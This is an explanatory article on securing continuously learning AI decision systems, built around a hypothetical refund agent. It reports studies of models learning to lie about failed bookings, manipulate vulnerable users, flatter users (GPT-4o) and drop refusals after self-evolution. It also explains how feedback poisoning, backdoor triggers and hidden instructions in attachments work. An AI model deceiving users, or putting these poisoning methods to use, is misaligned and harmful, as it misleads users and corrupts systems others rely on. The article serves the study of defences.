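# Secure continuous learning in autonomous AI decision systems

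## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

An autonomous decision system is software that takes in information about a case, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each choice. Some block card payments that look fraudulent, while others steer cars or write and run computer code. Engineers train most of these systems on a fixed body of data, release them and leave them unchanged until the next version. With continuous learning, the system's behaviour instead changes in response to new data while it is in use. This creates a security problem because much of the new data comes from people, some of whom would gain if the system learned the wrong thing.

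A system's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Written as π(a | o), it gives the probability of each action a after an observation o. The environment is whatever the system acts on and gets information from, including people. A dynamic environment changes while the system is at work, often without warning. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots that guard an office building. If a lift goes out of service, an intruder gets in, or one of the robots breaks, the working robots have to change their plans. The robots' own actions also change the building.

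*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) expresses the learning step as Π′ = f(Π, τ, r), where Π is the whole current system, τ is the record of what it observed and did on a task, r is the feedback on that task, and f is the procedure that produces the next version, Π′, from them. The learned state is the part of Π that experience can change: the model's weights (the numbers in a neural network that determine how it responds), stored memories, skills or tools, and working rules. Π′ always equals Π in a frozen system, but when a system keeps learning, anyone who can shape τ or r can influence Π′.

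### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses a software agent to settle refund claims. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, and pays the claim, refuses it, or passes it to staff. Each week customers rate 1,000 of the agent's decisions. Support staff correct decisions they think are wrong, and auditors check a small sample against the ledger, the retailer's record of payments, deliveries and returned goods. The retailer retrains the model weekly on the week's new data.

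Feedback is any signal about a past decision that the system learns from, such as a rating, a correction or an audit result. Those who supply it are parties, and they may have their own interests. The customer knows whether the kettle was broken but wants the money either way. Staff see the correspondence but not the kettle, and they are under pressure to clear a queue. Auditors have the best evidence, but they have it for the fewest cases and it arrives late. The customer also influences both terms of the learning step, because the text of the claim goes into τ and the star rating goes into r.

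Companies already sell such systems. Datawizz (2026), which makes tools for training specialised language models, announced a service that treats staff edits to a support agent's suggested replies as preference signals and reopened tickets as bad outcomes. The announcement is a press release, so it is evidence that the set-up is realistic, but not of how well it works.

### Why a frozen system gets worse

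Because the claims will change, freezing the agent would spare the retailer this difficulty but create another. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) sorts such changes by what shifts. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, as when the retailer starts to sell electric bicycles and receives claims about batteries. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when the share of justified claims jumps after Christmas. In concept drift, the same input comes to need a different answer. If the retailer cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen, a claim on day twenty that deserved a refund in May no longer deserves one in June.

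Holzinger and Colletti trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on earlier and later periods, using school portraits, Amazon reviews and research paper abstracts. Performance fell as the gap in time widened, and it fell fastest for the models that had been most accurate on their own period, because the details those models relied on were often the ones that changed most.

How much a frozen system's performance declines depends a good deal on its design. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, ordered a public set of payment transactions by date, trained a fraud detector on the first 60% and ran it unchanged on four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged payments that were fraud with the share of all fraud that it flagged, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Between 54% and 70%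 of the input features had shifted, though the tests found no concept drift. Retraining on later data raised F1 by 6% to 10% but did not stop the decline. Some of the decline may be due to fraud becoming rarer, from 4.32% of payments in the first window to 3.75% in the last. A second model in the study, trained on labelled cases of fraud, showed no significant loss. The first detector was trained without labels and flags unusual transactions, so changes in what is usual presumably affect it more. One dataset cannot confirm that explanation, but the second model's result is evidence against a general rule that frozen systems must decay.

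The case for continued learning is much stronger when a system has opponents. Some malicious software generates the web addresses through which it contacts its operators, and security firms train detectors to spot these addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) reports tests of three such detectors across several years. Versions trained on 2017 data missed a substantial portion of later addresses, and versions from 2023 started well but got rapidly worse within one or two years. Yearly retraining improved them only briefly. The refund agent is in a similar position, since people who make a living from false claims will change their stories once the old ones stop working. A system therefore often most needs to keep learning where somebody profits from teaching it badly.

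### Four routes into the learned state

Gao and colleagues count a reaction to new information as learning only if it has a persistent effect that changes the policy. Praise during a chat may change the chatbot's next reply, but it doesn't change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Gao and colleagues reserve "self-evolving" for agents that take some initiative in their own learning. "Continuous learning" is broader and includes retraining that engineers schedule. An update channel is any route by which new material changes the learned state. Channels differ in how fast they act, whom they affect, and how easy their changes are to see.

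A deployed system usually learns most slowly through changes to its weights. In 2017 Stoica and colleagues observed that most AI systems made decisions within a second but received new models daily "or in the best case hourly". They thought this poorly suited to environments that change continually, and called for systems that keep learning while making decisions that are "timely, robust, and secure".

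The code editor Cursor now comes close to the hourly figure with a language model. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its policy to earn more of a numerical reward). Suppose that Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. Showing a suggestion then earns on average

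0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. The reward in actual use is more complicated, but the principle is the same. Each logged suggestion a, made in a situation s, contributes R · ∇ log π(a | s) to the change in the weights. The second factor is the direction that would make the same suggestion likelier next time, and R is the reward that the user's keypress produced. A keypress is therefore a multiplier on a change to the model.

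The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor must release each new version to its users to collect data for the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, an agent for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours, running automated tests before each release. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the figures are the company's own. Such frequent releases are unusual. Jain notes that most language model providers give users a new model only every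 few months.

A change in the weights affects everyone who uses the model. It is also the hardest kind of change to inspect, because nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading millions of altered numbers. The operator has to run tests to see how the model's behaviour has changed, and those tests cover only the cases their designers thought of.

Memory can take effect within minutes. Since April 2024, ChatGPT users have been able to tell it to remember a fact for later conversations. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process that, from April 2025, also reviewed past chats and wrote memories unprompted. The 2026 version extends this to an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. One reason for the change was that older notes went out of date. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of two contradictory saved memories, "I'm training for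 a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

A memory of this kind affects one user, who can read a summary of it and correct it. That makes it far easier to inspect than weights. However, according to OpenAI's help page, the summary may not include every detail the memory can draw on, and telling ChatGPT not to mention something again does not delete the source.

Memory can be shared across users. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reviews many agents' past sessions and rewrites their memory. It looks for patterns that a single agent could not detect, such as recurring mistakes or preferences shared by a team. Developers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. Anthropic, which sells the product, says that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by its customer Harvey,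 a legal AI company. If the refund agent had a shared memory, a note based on one customer's story could influence the decision on another customer's claim.

Skills and tools are procedures, often program code, that an agent writes or improves and then reuses. Gao and colleagues list many such research systems. One of them, Agent Workflow Memory, stores sequences of steps that worked so that the agent does not have to plan from scratch. Another edits its own code. A new skill has no effect until a task calls for it, which may be weeks later, and then it affects every user with such a task. People can read and test code if someone notices that it has changed. Suppose the refund agent learns to skip the delivery check whenever the courier's website fails to respond. Each line of that skill may look sensible, but the agent will still pay any false claim made while the website is down.

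Working rules are the standing instructions that accompany every case and the workflow that determines which step comes next. Gao and colleagues describe methods for an agent to rewrite its own instructions based on results, or to extract general rules from its past successes and failures. A changed rule immediately affects everyone whose case it covers. Rules are also the easiest part of the learned state to read. A reviewer can check in seconds whether a line such as "customers with more than ten orders rarely make false claims" makes sense, but it takes much longer to work out how the rule will affect several thousand claims or to find out whose cases it came from.

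### Forgetting, and how fast to adapt

A neural network stores what it knows across the same shared weights, so training on new material can also overwrite earlier knowledge, often abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the retailer retrains its agent on January's surge in Christmas returns, the agent may handle garden furniture worse in June. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy: mixing old data with the new, limiting how far important weights can move, and adding fresh capacity for each new skill. All three try to balance preserving what the system knows against adapting to what is new. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested methods designed to limit forgetting on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. In this setting, the volume of sensor data often makes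 it infeasible to keep everything and retrain from scratch. The methods cut cost indicators by more than 40% against alternatives that included plain retraining on the new data and a separate model for each configuration. But changing how quickly an agent adapts doesn't separate true lessons from false ones, because a fast-adapting agent learns from dishonest customers as quickly as from honest ones, and an agent that resists change holds on to false lessons as firmly as true ones.

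### Security, noise and safety

A secure system keeps certain properties even when someone attacks them, traditionally integrity, confidentiality and availability. For the refund agent, integrity means that its decisions and learned state change only in ways that legitimate feedback justifies. Confidentiality means that nobody gets information from the agent that they have no right to know, such as another customer's address or the sum below which it pays without checking. Availability means that the agent keeps working and learning. An attacker who sends so much contradictory feedback that the retailer switches learning off has damaged availability, even without stealing anything. Stoica and colleagues concentrated on integrity and confidentiality, but availability also deserves attention in a system whose value lies in keeping up with events.

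Robustness to noise is a weaker property than robustness to deliberate manipulation. Suppose that 30 of the week's 1,000 raters press the wrong star by accident. Their mistakes are spread across many kinds of claims, some too high and some too low, and largely cancel out. Suppose instead that 30 raters act together and rate only claims that a bottle of perfume never arrived. The agent handles perhaps 60 of these a week, so the group supplies half the ratings on them, even though the overall share of bad ratings is still 3%. A method that copes well with accidental errors may fail completely against coordinated ones, because the group chose where its errors would benefit it most.

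Safety is broader than either, since it concerns harm from any cause. The refund agent could do serious harm without an attacker, for instance by learning from honest ratings that customers prefer to get refunds. It could also have a serious security flaw for a year and hurt no one because no one had found it. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, took a conservative view of continuous learning in IBM's magazine. He said static weights are a basis for trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A continuously learning model might behave differently for different users, which he considered a problem for both security and consistency.

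In 2017, Stoica and colleagues warned that poisoning (supplying data or feedback to change what a system learns) would matter more as systems began to learn continually from their surroundings. They thought systems that retrain periodically were particularly vulnerable if the labels came from unreliable sources. They pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation and quickly became abusive on Twitter. Their proposals included provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what it changed, and replay, the ability to rerun past computations without a fraudulent source. For the refund agent, provenance would mean knowing which of a week's 1,000 ratings had changed the weights and which had ended up in a note or a rule.

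## What feedback measures, and how honest feedback misleads

Even with full provenance, the retailer would have to decide what its customers' ratings were evidence of. A customer who gives five stars after a refund is honestly reporting that he is pleased to have the money, but his rating doesn't show whether the retailer owed it to him, and he may not know.

### Four kinds of feedback

An explicit rating is a score that someone gives when asked, such as a number of stars. A correction replaces the system's decision with one that someone thinks is better. Implicit behaviour is anything people do for their own reasons that a system then learns from, such as accepting one of Cursor's suggested edits. A measured outcome is a fact that someone establishes afterwards, such as that the broken kettle came back to the warehouse. The table compares what each offers the refund agent, using delays that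 fit the invented retailer.

| Feedback | Evidence of | Delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | How the customer felt about the decision | Minutes to days | Whether the claim was justified, what it cost, and the views of people who don't rate |
| Staff correction | What a colleague would have decided from the same messages | Hours to days | Facts outside the messages, and decisions nobody reviewed |
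| Later behaviour | What the customer did next, such as ordering again | Days to months | The reason, since a silent customer may be content or may have given up |
| Audited outcome | Whether the ledger supports the decision | Weeks | Claims outside the sample, and how politely the agent handled them |

Feedback is especially misleading when a decision affects who can comment on it. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote an interaction history for a simulated medical adviser. One patient went to the emergency department on its advice, turned out to have had a panic attack, and eight hours later gave it 2 points out of 100. Another, whom it had only reassured, gave it 99. A reassured patient who died would have given no score. With this history in its memory, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, citing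 the high scores that reassurance had received.

### How a learning loop fails without an attacker

Such a system can drift by itself away from the result its operator wants, even as its scores improve. This can happen when the feedback signal differs from that result, the learner changes its policy to increase the signal, and its decisions affect what data it gets next.

A difference between signal and result is often harmless. Let V(a) be the real value of action a, and B(a) the amount by which its average rating overstates that value on the same scale. Ratings then estimate V(a) + B(a). A learner that follows them will prefer a bad action b to a good action g only if

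B(b) − B(g) > V(g) − V(b),

which means that the ratings flatter the bad action by more than the good one is really better. Moody customers do little harm because their moods affect both actions about equally. Refunds are a harder case because almost everyone likes to get one. Collecting more ratings doesn't help either, since a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong sum.

Suppose the retailer's 1,000 weekly ratings cover all its refund claims, each for £40. The ledger supports 800 of the claims. The other 200 come from customers who have honestly misread the returns policy. At first the agent pays 720 of the justified claims and 40 of the unjustified ones. Customers give 4.6 stars on average after a refund and 1.8 after a refusal, whether or not the decision was right. Retraining on these ratings teaches the agent to refund everyone.

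| Policy | Claims | Refunds | Average rating | Paid on unjustified claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1,000 | 760 | 3.9 | £1,600 |
| Refund everyone, first week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 | £8,000 |
| Refund everyone, after word spreads | 1,200 | 1,200 | 4.6 | £16,000 |

A third of the rise in ratings is deserved, because the agent now pays 80 customers whom it used to refuse wrongly. The rest comes from 160 refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. The ratings look the same in both cases, but auditors could tell the refunds apart. If they check 20 refunds a week, they will find about four unjustified ones where they used to find one. But if their results take a month to arrive, the retailer will by then have lost at least £25,600 more than under the original policy. And if training gives each audit result the same weight as one rating, 20 results will have little effect on what the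 agent learns from 1,000 ratings.

Whether the learner optimizes for the feedback signal depends on how engineers built the system. A fixed rule that blocks payment without a delivery record would prevent some of these losses regardless of what the agent had learned. A weak training method may also fail to find the mistake that feedback rewards.

A single round of training on last month's ratings could cause the first error, even without a loop feeding the agent's decisions back into the data. The loop then removes the evidence against what the agent learned. Once the agent pays every claim, it collects no ratings of well-explained refusals, and staff get no disputed refusals to correct. Easy refunds also attract more claims. The same loop could work in the retailer's favour if the losses came back as feedback promptly and with enough weight. It reinforces the error when the costs fall on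 someone whose losses never reach the training data.

### Training on what users like

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each round, the researchers collected the model's conversations with simulated users, then trained it to be more likely to give the replies that had received a thumbs-up and less likely to give those that had received a thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

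In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The training method relied only on random variation in the model's replies to find such behaviours, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds across the settings.

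Williams and Carroll's team also simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) found no difference between this model and the original. An average over all users can therefore hide serious harm to a few. The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers also called one of their four settings unrealistic.

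A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

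The new model's results looked good in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions and in a live comparison with a small number of users. The comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a flaw that users liked. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

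OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use, including user feedback, for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour fell short of what it expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The episode confirms that feedback from real users can favour a worse model, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the change in behaviour. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the causes. User ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

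### Systems that improve themselves

Signals other than user ratings can also mislead a system. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended and harmful results. They studied changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow, and for three of these four they compared safety before and after learning.

| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
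|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero, on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | SEAgent, on UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Unsafe actions completed on a computer | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, on Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute-Zero sets itself programming problems and learns from whether its solutions run correctly. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems or solutions it had trained on. The damage varied with the test. On a broader set of harmful requests, the same model's share of safe answers fell only from 70.5% to 63.5%. When the researchers instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, its share fell to 52.25%. They suspect that pressure to do well at the task weakens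 earlier safety training. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that training on harmless material can make a model less safe, and that the training method affects how much.

SE-Agent stored strategies from earlier programming tasks without changing its weights. Its success rate on a set of 50 tasks rose from 46% to 60%, which would have pleased an operator who watched only that number, but it also refused less often. Some of the fall in refusals may have come from the prompt that supplied the memories, which also encouraged the agent to use them to complete its current task.

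AFlow rearranges the steps an agent follows. Its final workflow made three attempts at each task and chose the best, which raised accuracy on a programming test from 81.6% to 93.3%. On requests for malicious software, the selection step could choose the most complete attempt, which was also the most harmful.

To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, while the second was more sensitive. Across eight models, between 56% and 76% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify the patients.

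### The agent that gave needless refunds

Shao and colleagues also tested something close to the invented refund agent. They gave a customer service agent a memory in which refunds had a 99.5% success rate and policy explanations had a 2% rate. The memory included three successful and three failed cases. In one of the successes, a customer had asked about the return policy, received a refund without requesting it, and given a score of 99 out of 100. When asked "What is your exchange policy?", Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order in full.

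The researchers wrote ten such cases for each of four fields and tried them on seven models. In one run, an automated judge found that memory had led to an inappropriate decision in 63 of 70 customer service answers, but in only 22 of 70 financial ones. Across all four fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 39 of 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Shao and colleagues think that models resist more when a question involves obvious danger or crime. A needless refund involves neither, so a retailer can't count on that resistance.

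These memories were extreme, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test therefore shows that models will follow such a history, but not that one would arise in practice. To see whether one would, the researchers had an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B deal with simulated customers for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Ten questions is a small sample. It is also hard to check how the customers in this experiment judged refunds, because the prompt the paper prints for the simulated customer who scores the agent is about the sale of a drone and rewards only lies.

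Newer models have mostly done no better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran a 40-case test of the same design on eleven models available by January 2026. With the misleading memories, ten models gave unsafe answers to 90% to 100% of the customer service questions. Without memories, none exceeded 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the eleventh, gave no unsafe answers in any field. In the sales cases, the other ten were already unsafe 40% to 80% of the time without memories, so memory can't explain those failures. The 2025 study had reported no unsafe answers in that condition. The two teams overlap, so this is a useful update but not an independent replication.

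Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance didn't extend to tools. It produced unsafe outcomes in 40% of the tasks where it could reuse a tool it had written. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.2, which had failed every customer service case with memories. A good result on one update channel therefore doesn't show that the others are safe.

Stored experience can make an agent less safe even without misleading scores. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines cases where it turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Much of that experience consisted of harmless instructions for doing things. A routine for lighting something may be safe by itself but dangerous in a particular household. A refund agent whose memory holds mainly completed payments has a similar problem because it has few examples of when to stop.

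*SEABench* (2026) gives a better idea of how much learning adds to existing faults. Self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while the same models without evolution had 833 (24%). *SEABench* warns that its cases may not be representative, so neither rate predicts how often agents would fail in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that many failures blamed on learning would have happened anyway.

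### Whether better feedback closes the gap

Better feedback signals may not fix all these systems. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where users come to regret what they once liked, but it wouldn't help the retailer much, because a customer with an undeserved refund may remain satisfied for years.

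Filtering the feedback has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter caught less often. The researchers also mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, this did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model appeared safer than it was.

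Warning agents about their memories helps somewhat. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and to decide independently, which reduced the average rate of unsafe answers in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the 2026 test by Liu and colleagues, the ten susceptible models still gave unsafe answers to 70% to 100% of customer service questions after a warning. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Each field had ten questions, so a single answer changes a rate by ten percentage points, but the failure in customer service is too consistent to be chance.

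Other researchers inspect what the agent is about to learn or do. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) deals with agents that succeed by unsafe means and save the method as a reusable skill. It describes a safeguard that blocks the spread of such skills, and a variant that keeps performance close to that of an unprotected agent. *SEABench* tests monitoring of the written reasoning of agents that learn without changing their weights. That limit matters because training the weights can change the reasoning too. When Williams and Carroll's team trained a model's weights on user ratings, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that took the reasoning at face value would miss the harm.

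Measured outcomes come closest to what the retailer wants, but they are biased if they cover only part of it. An agent that learned only from audited losses on refunds could eliminate those losses by refusing every claim, including the 800 that the retailer owes each week. The auditors would also have to check refusals, and count wrongly refused claims as the same kind of error as wrongly paid refunds.

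## Poisoning through ratings, rewards and experience

Poisoning means supplying data or feedback in order to change what a system learns. Customers who misread the returns policy mislead the refund agent by accident. Others may mislead it deliberately, and they can choose the claims that gain them the most. Unlike accidental errors, which largely cancel out, an attacker's errors all bias the agent in the same direction.

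### What counts as poisoning

Two other attacks resemble poisoning but leave the learned state unchanged. In the first, a customer may find a wording that gets the agent to pay a claim for a kettle that works. The policy π(a | o) stays the same, but the customer has found an observation o for which it gives the wrong action. In the second, a customer may attach a receipt containing an instruction to approve the claim, printed in white on a white background. The agent may follow the instruction while the receipt is in its input, then handle the next claim normally. Poisoning can be distinguished from these attacks by removing the attacker's material and checking how the agent decides other customers' claims. If it now decides them differently because of the attack, it has learned something from the attacker.

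Either trick can poison a system that keeps learning. Once the agent has paid the claim for the working kettle and the customer has given five stars, the claim and the rating go into the week's training data as an example of a good decision. If the agent copies the hidden instruction into its notes, the note becomes a poisoned memory that can affect customers who never saw the receipt.

### Describing an attacker

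Researchers usually describe an attacker by access, knowledge, budget and aim. Access means the update channels that the attacker can write to. These may go beyond ratings and corrections. For example, someone at the courier firm could alter the delivery records that the auditors rely on. Knowledge ranges from what any customer can see to a full copy of the model and its training code. Researchers often assume full knowledge to find the worst case, so their success rates may be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

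Two quantities measure the budget. The contamination rate, ε, is the share of incoming feedback that the attacker controls. If 30 of the week's 1,000 raters work together, ε is 3%. The corruption budget, C, adds up the size of every alteration over the whole period:

C = Σ |r̃ₜ − rₜ|,

where rₜ is the honest rating at step t and r̃ₜ is the rating the agent receives. Thirty people who each give five stars where one was deserved use up 120 stars a week, or 1,200 in ten weeks, while ε stays at 3%. Malicious software that added a tenth of a star to all 1,000 ratings would have an ε of 100% but use only 100 stars a week. Proofs that limit the damage from bad feedback usually assume a bound on one of these quantities, and a bound on one may allow a great deal of the other.

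An attacker may want to cause general damage, as when a competitor wants the agent to make worse decisions on everything. Others may have a single target, such as getting the agent to pay every claim for missing perfume. An attacker may also want to plant a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until a claim contains a particular phrase, and then pays it. Release tests can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

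An adaptive attacker watches the system learn and chooses each new input accordingly. With the same access and budget, this attacker can do at least as much damage as one who plans everything in advance, since they could always follow the same plan. In practice the advantage may be large. Suppose the perfume group prepares ten weeks of ratings, but in the third week the retailer starts to require a signature for perfume deliveries, which makes the remaining ratings useless. A group that files a few test claims after each retraining would notice the change and switch to another product. It could also learn by trial and error how many similar ratings the retailer accepts before becoming suspicious.

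### What Tay learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that based its replies on its interactions with people, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company shut it down 16 hours later, after it posted a series of inflammatory tweets, which Microsoft blamed on an attack by trolls. Tay has become the standard example of a machine that learned bad behaviour from its users.

The evidence that Tay learned from users is weaker than the story suggests. Tay would repeat a sentence if asked, and some of its worst tweets were text that users had dictated this way. Those tweets show that strangers could control what Tay published, but not that it would have written anything similar for someone else. Other offensive replies weren't dictated, and earlier conversations may have influenced them. Microsoft hasn't published enough about how Tay worked to settle how much of its behaviour came from learning during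 those 16 hours. Tay is good evidence that hostile users will turn up within hours of a release, but it reveals little about how easily they can change a model's weights.

### Teaching a model with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only an ordinary chatbot user's access. The attacker writes prompts and votes the model's responses up or down, but can't write or edit the responses. The developer later trains the model on these votes together with everyone else's.

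Votes can only strengthen or weaken what the model already produces, and a model won't describe an imaginary animal it has never come across. To teach the model something new, the attacker therefore puts a true answer and a false one into the prompt and asks the model to pick between them at random. The attacker upvotes the response whenever the model picks the false answer. The developer then has a record of a response that the model wrote and a user liked.

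The random choice matters because of how training works. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer to the attacker's prompt, and let s = ln(p/(1 − p)), a score that rises as the false answer becomes likelier. Under the rule that Cursor used for its Tab model, each response changes the weights in proportion to R · ∇ log π. With R = 1 for an upvote, a false answer pushes s up by 1 − p. With R = −1 for a downvote, a true answer pushes s up by p. The false answer appears with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p, so the average push is

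p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is zero when the model is certain of either answer and greatest when p is one half. The training methods in the study use more complicated formulas, but for the same reason Hillel and colleagues designed their prompts so that the model would give the false answer often enough to be rewarded, but not so reliably that it had nothing left to learn. In their tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B 47%.

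The formula also shows that an adaptive attacker can make each rating more effective by first watching how the agent decides. If the refund agent pays one type of false claim 2% of the time and another type 50% of the time, a rating on the second type has about thirteen times the effect. An attacker can identify the second type by filing a few claims of each.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. A tenth of these were poisoned, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, learns from individual votes. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the imaginary animal. The attack increased how often it chose the false one from 5% to 51%. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the test question,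 presumably because the training examples then looked more like the test.

The attack also worked on subjects where a false answer could do harm. With the same amount of poison, the model chose false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. Another version of the attack taught the model to write programs that don't check whether a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept data. The model put this flaw in 60% of the programs it wrote. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who relied on such a test would have seen nothing wrong.

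### Limits of the voting attack

Most of the headline figures come from questions with two possible answers, where a model that guesses is wrong half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the attack destroyed a strong preference for the truth, but not that the model came to prefer the falsehood. A figure of 65% does suggest a modest preference for the falsehood. The false news results start from a high baseline because small models often invent answers to vague financial questions.

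The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the news when the training set had 1,000 to 5,000 examples and 10% to 40% of them were poisoned. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false content. But the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers when the researchers wrote false examples directly into the preference training data, which an ordinary user can't do.

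The insecure programs are the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If they are right, the refund agent is one of the more vulnerable systems, because it already knows how to pay a claim and the attacker only has to make it do so more often. But no one has tested this attack on an agent that handles money.

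The training method also made a large difference. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of responses where a person preferred one to the other, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. These rates are far below the 51% and 65% that Hillel and colleagues got with KTO, although they call the DPO results comparable to their others. The results better support their claim that the weakness isn't unique to one method.

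Finally, the researchers simulated the feedback. They assembled the votes an attacker would have cast and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. They didn't attack a company's live feedback system, and they note that commercial providers may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. A provider might well notice one account casting 200 votes on the same imaginary animal. Spreading the votes over many accounts would make the attack harder to spot, but it would also take more work.

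### Whether the number or the share matters

The false news experiments give some reason to doubt that millions of honest votes would protect a large company from a few hundred bad ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, against the 34% baseline. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned examples all shifting the model in the same direction, while clean feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract the shift.

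In the earlier paper *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a paid annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy on requests with the secret word from 75% to 44%. But the secret word affected the finished chatbot only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, a share that Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker.

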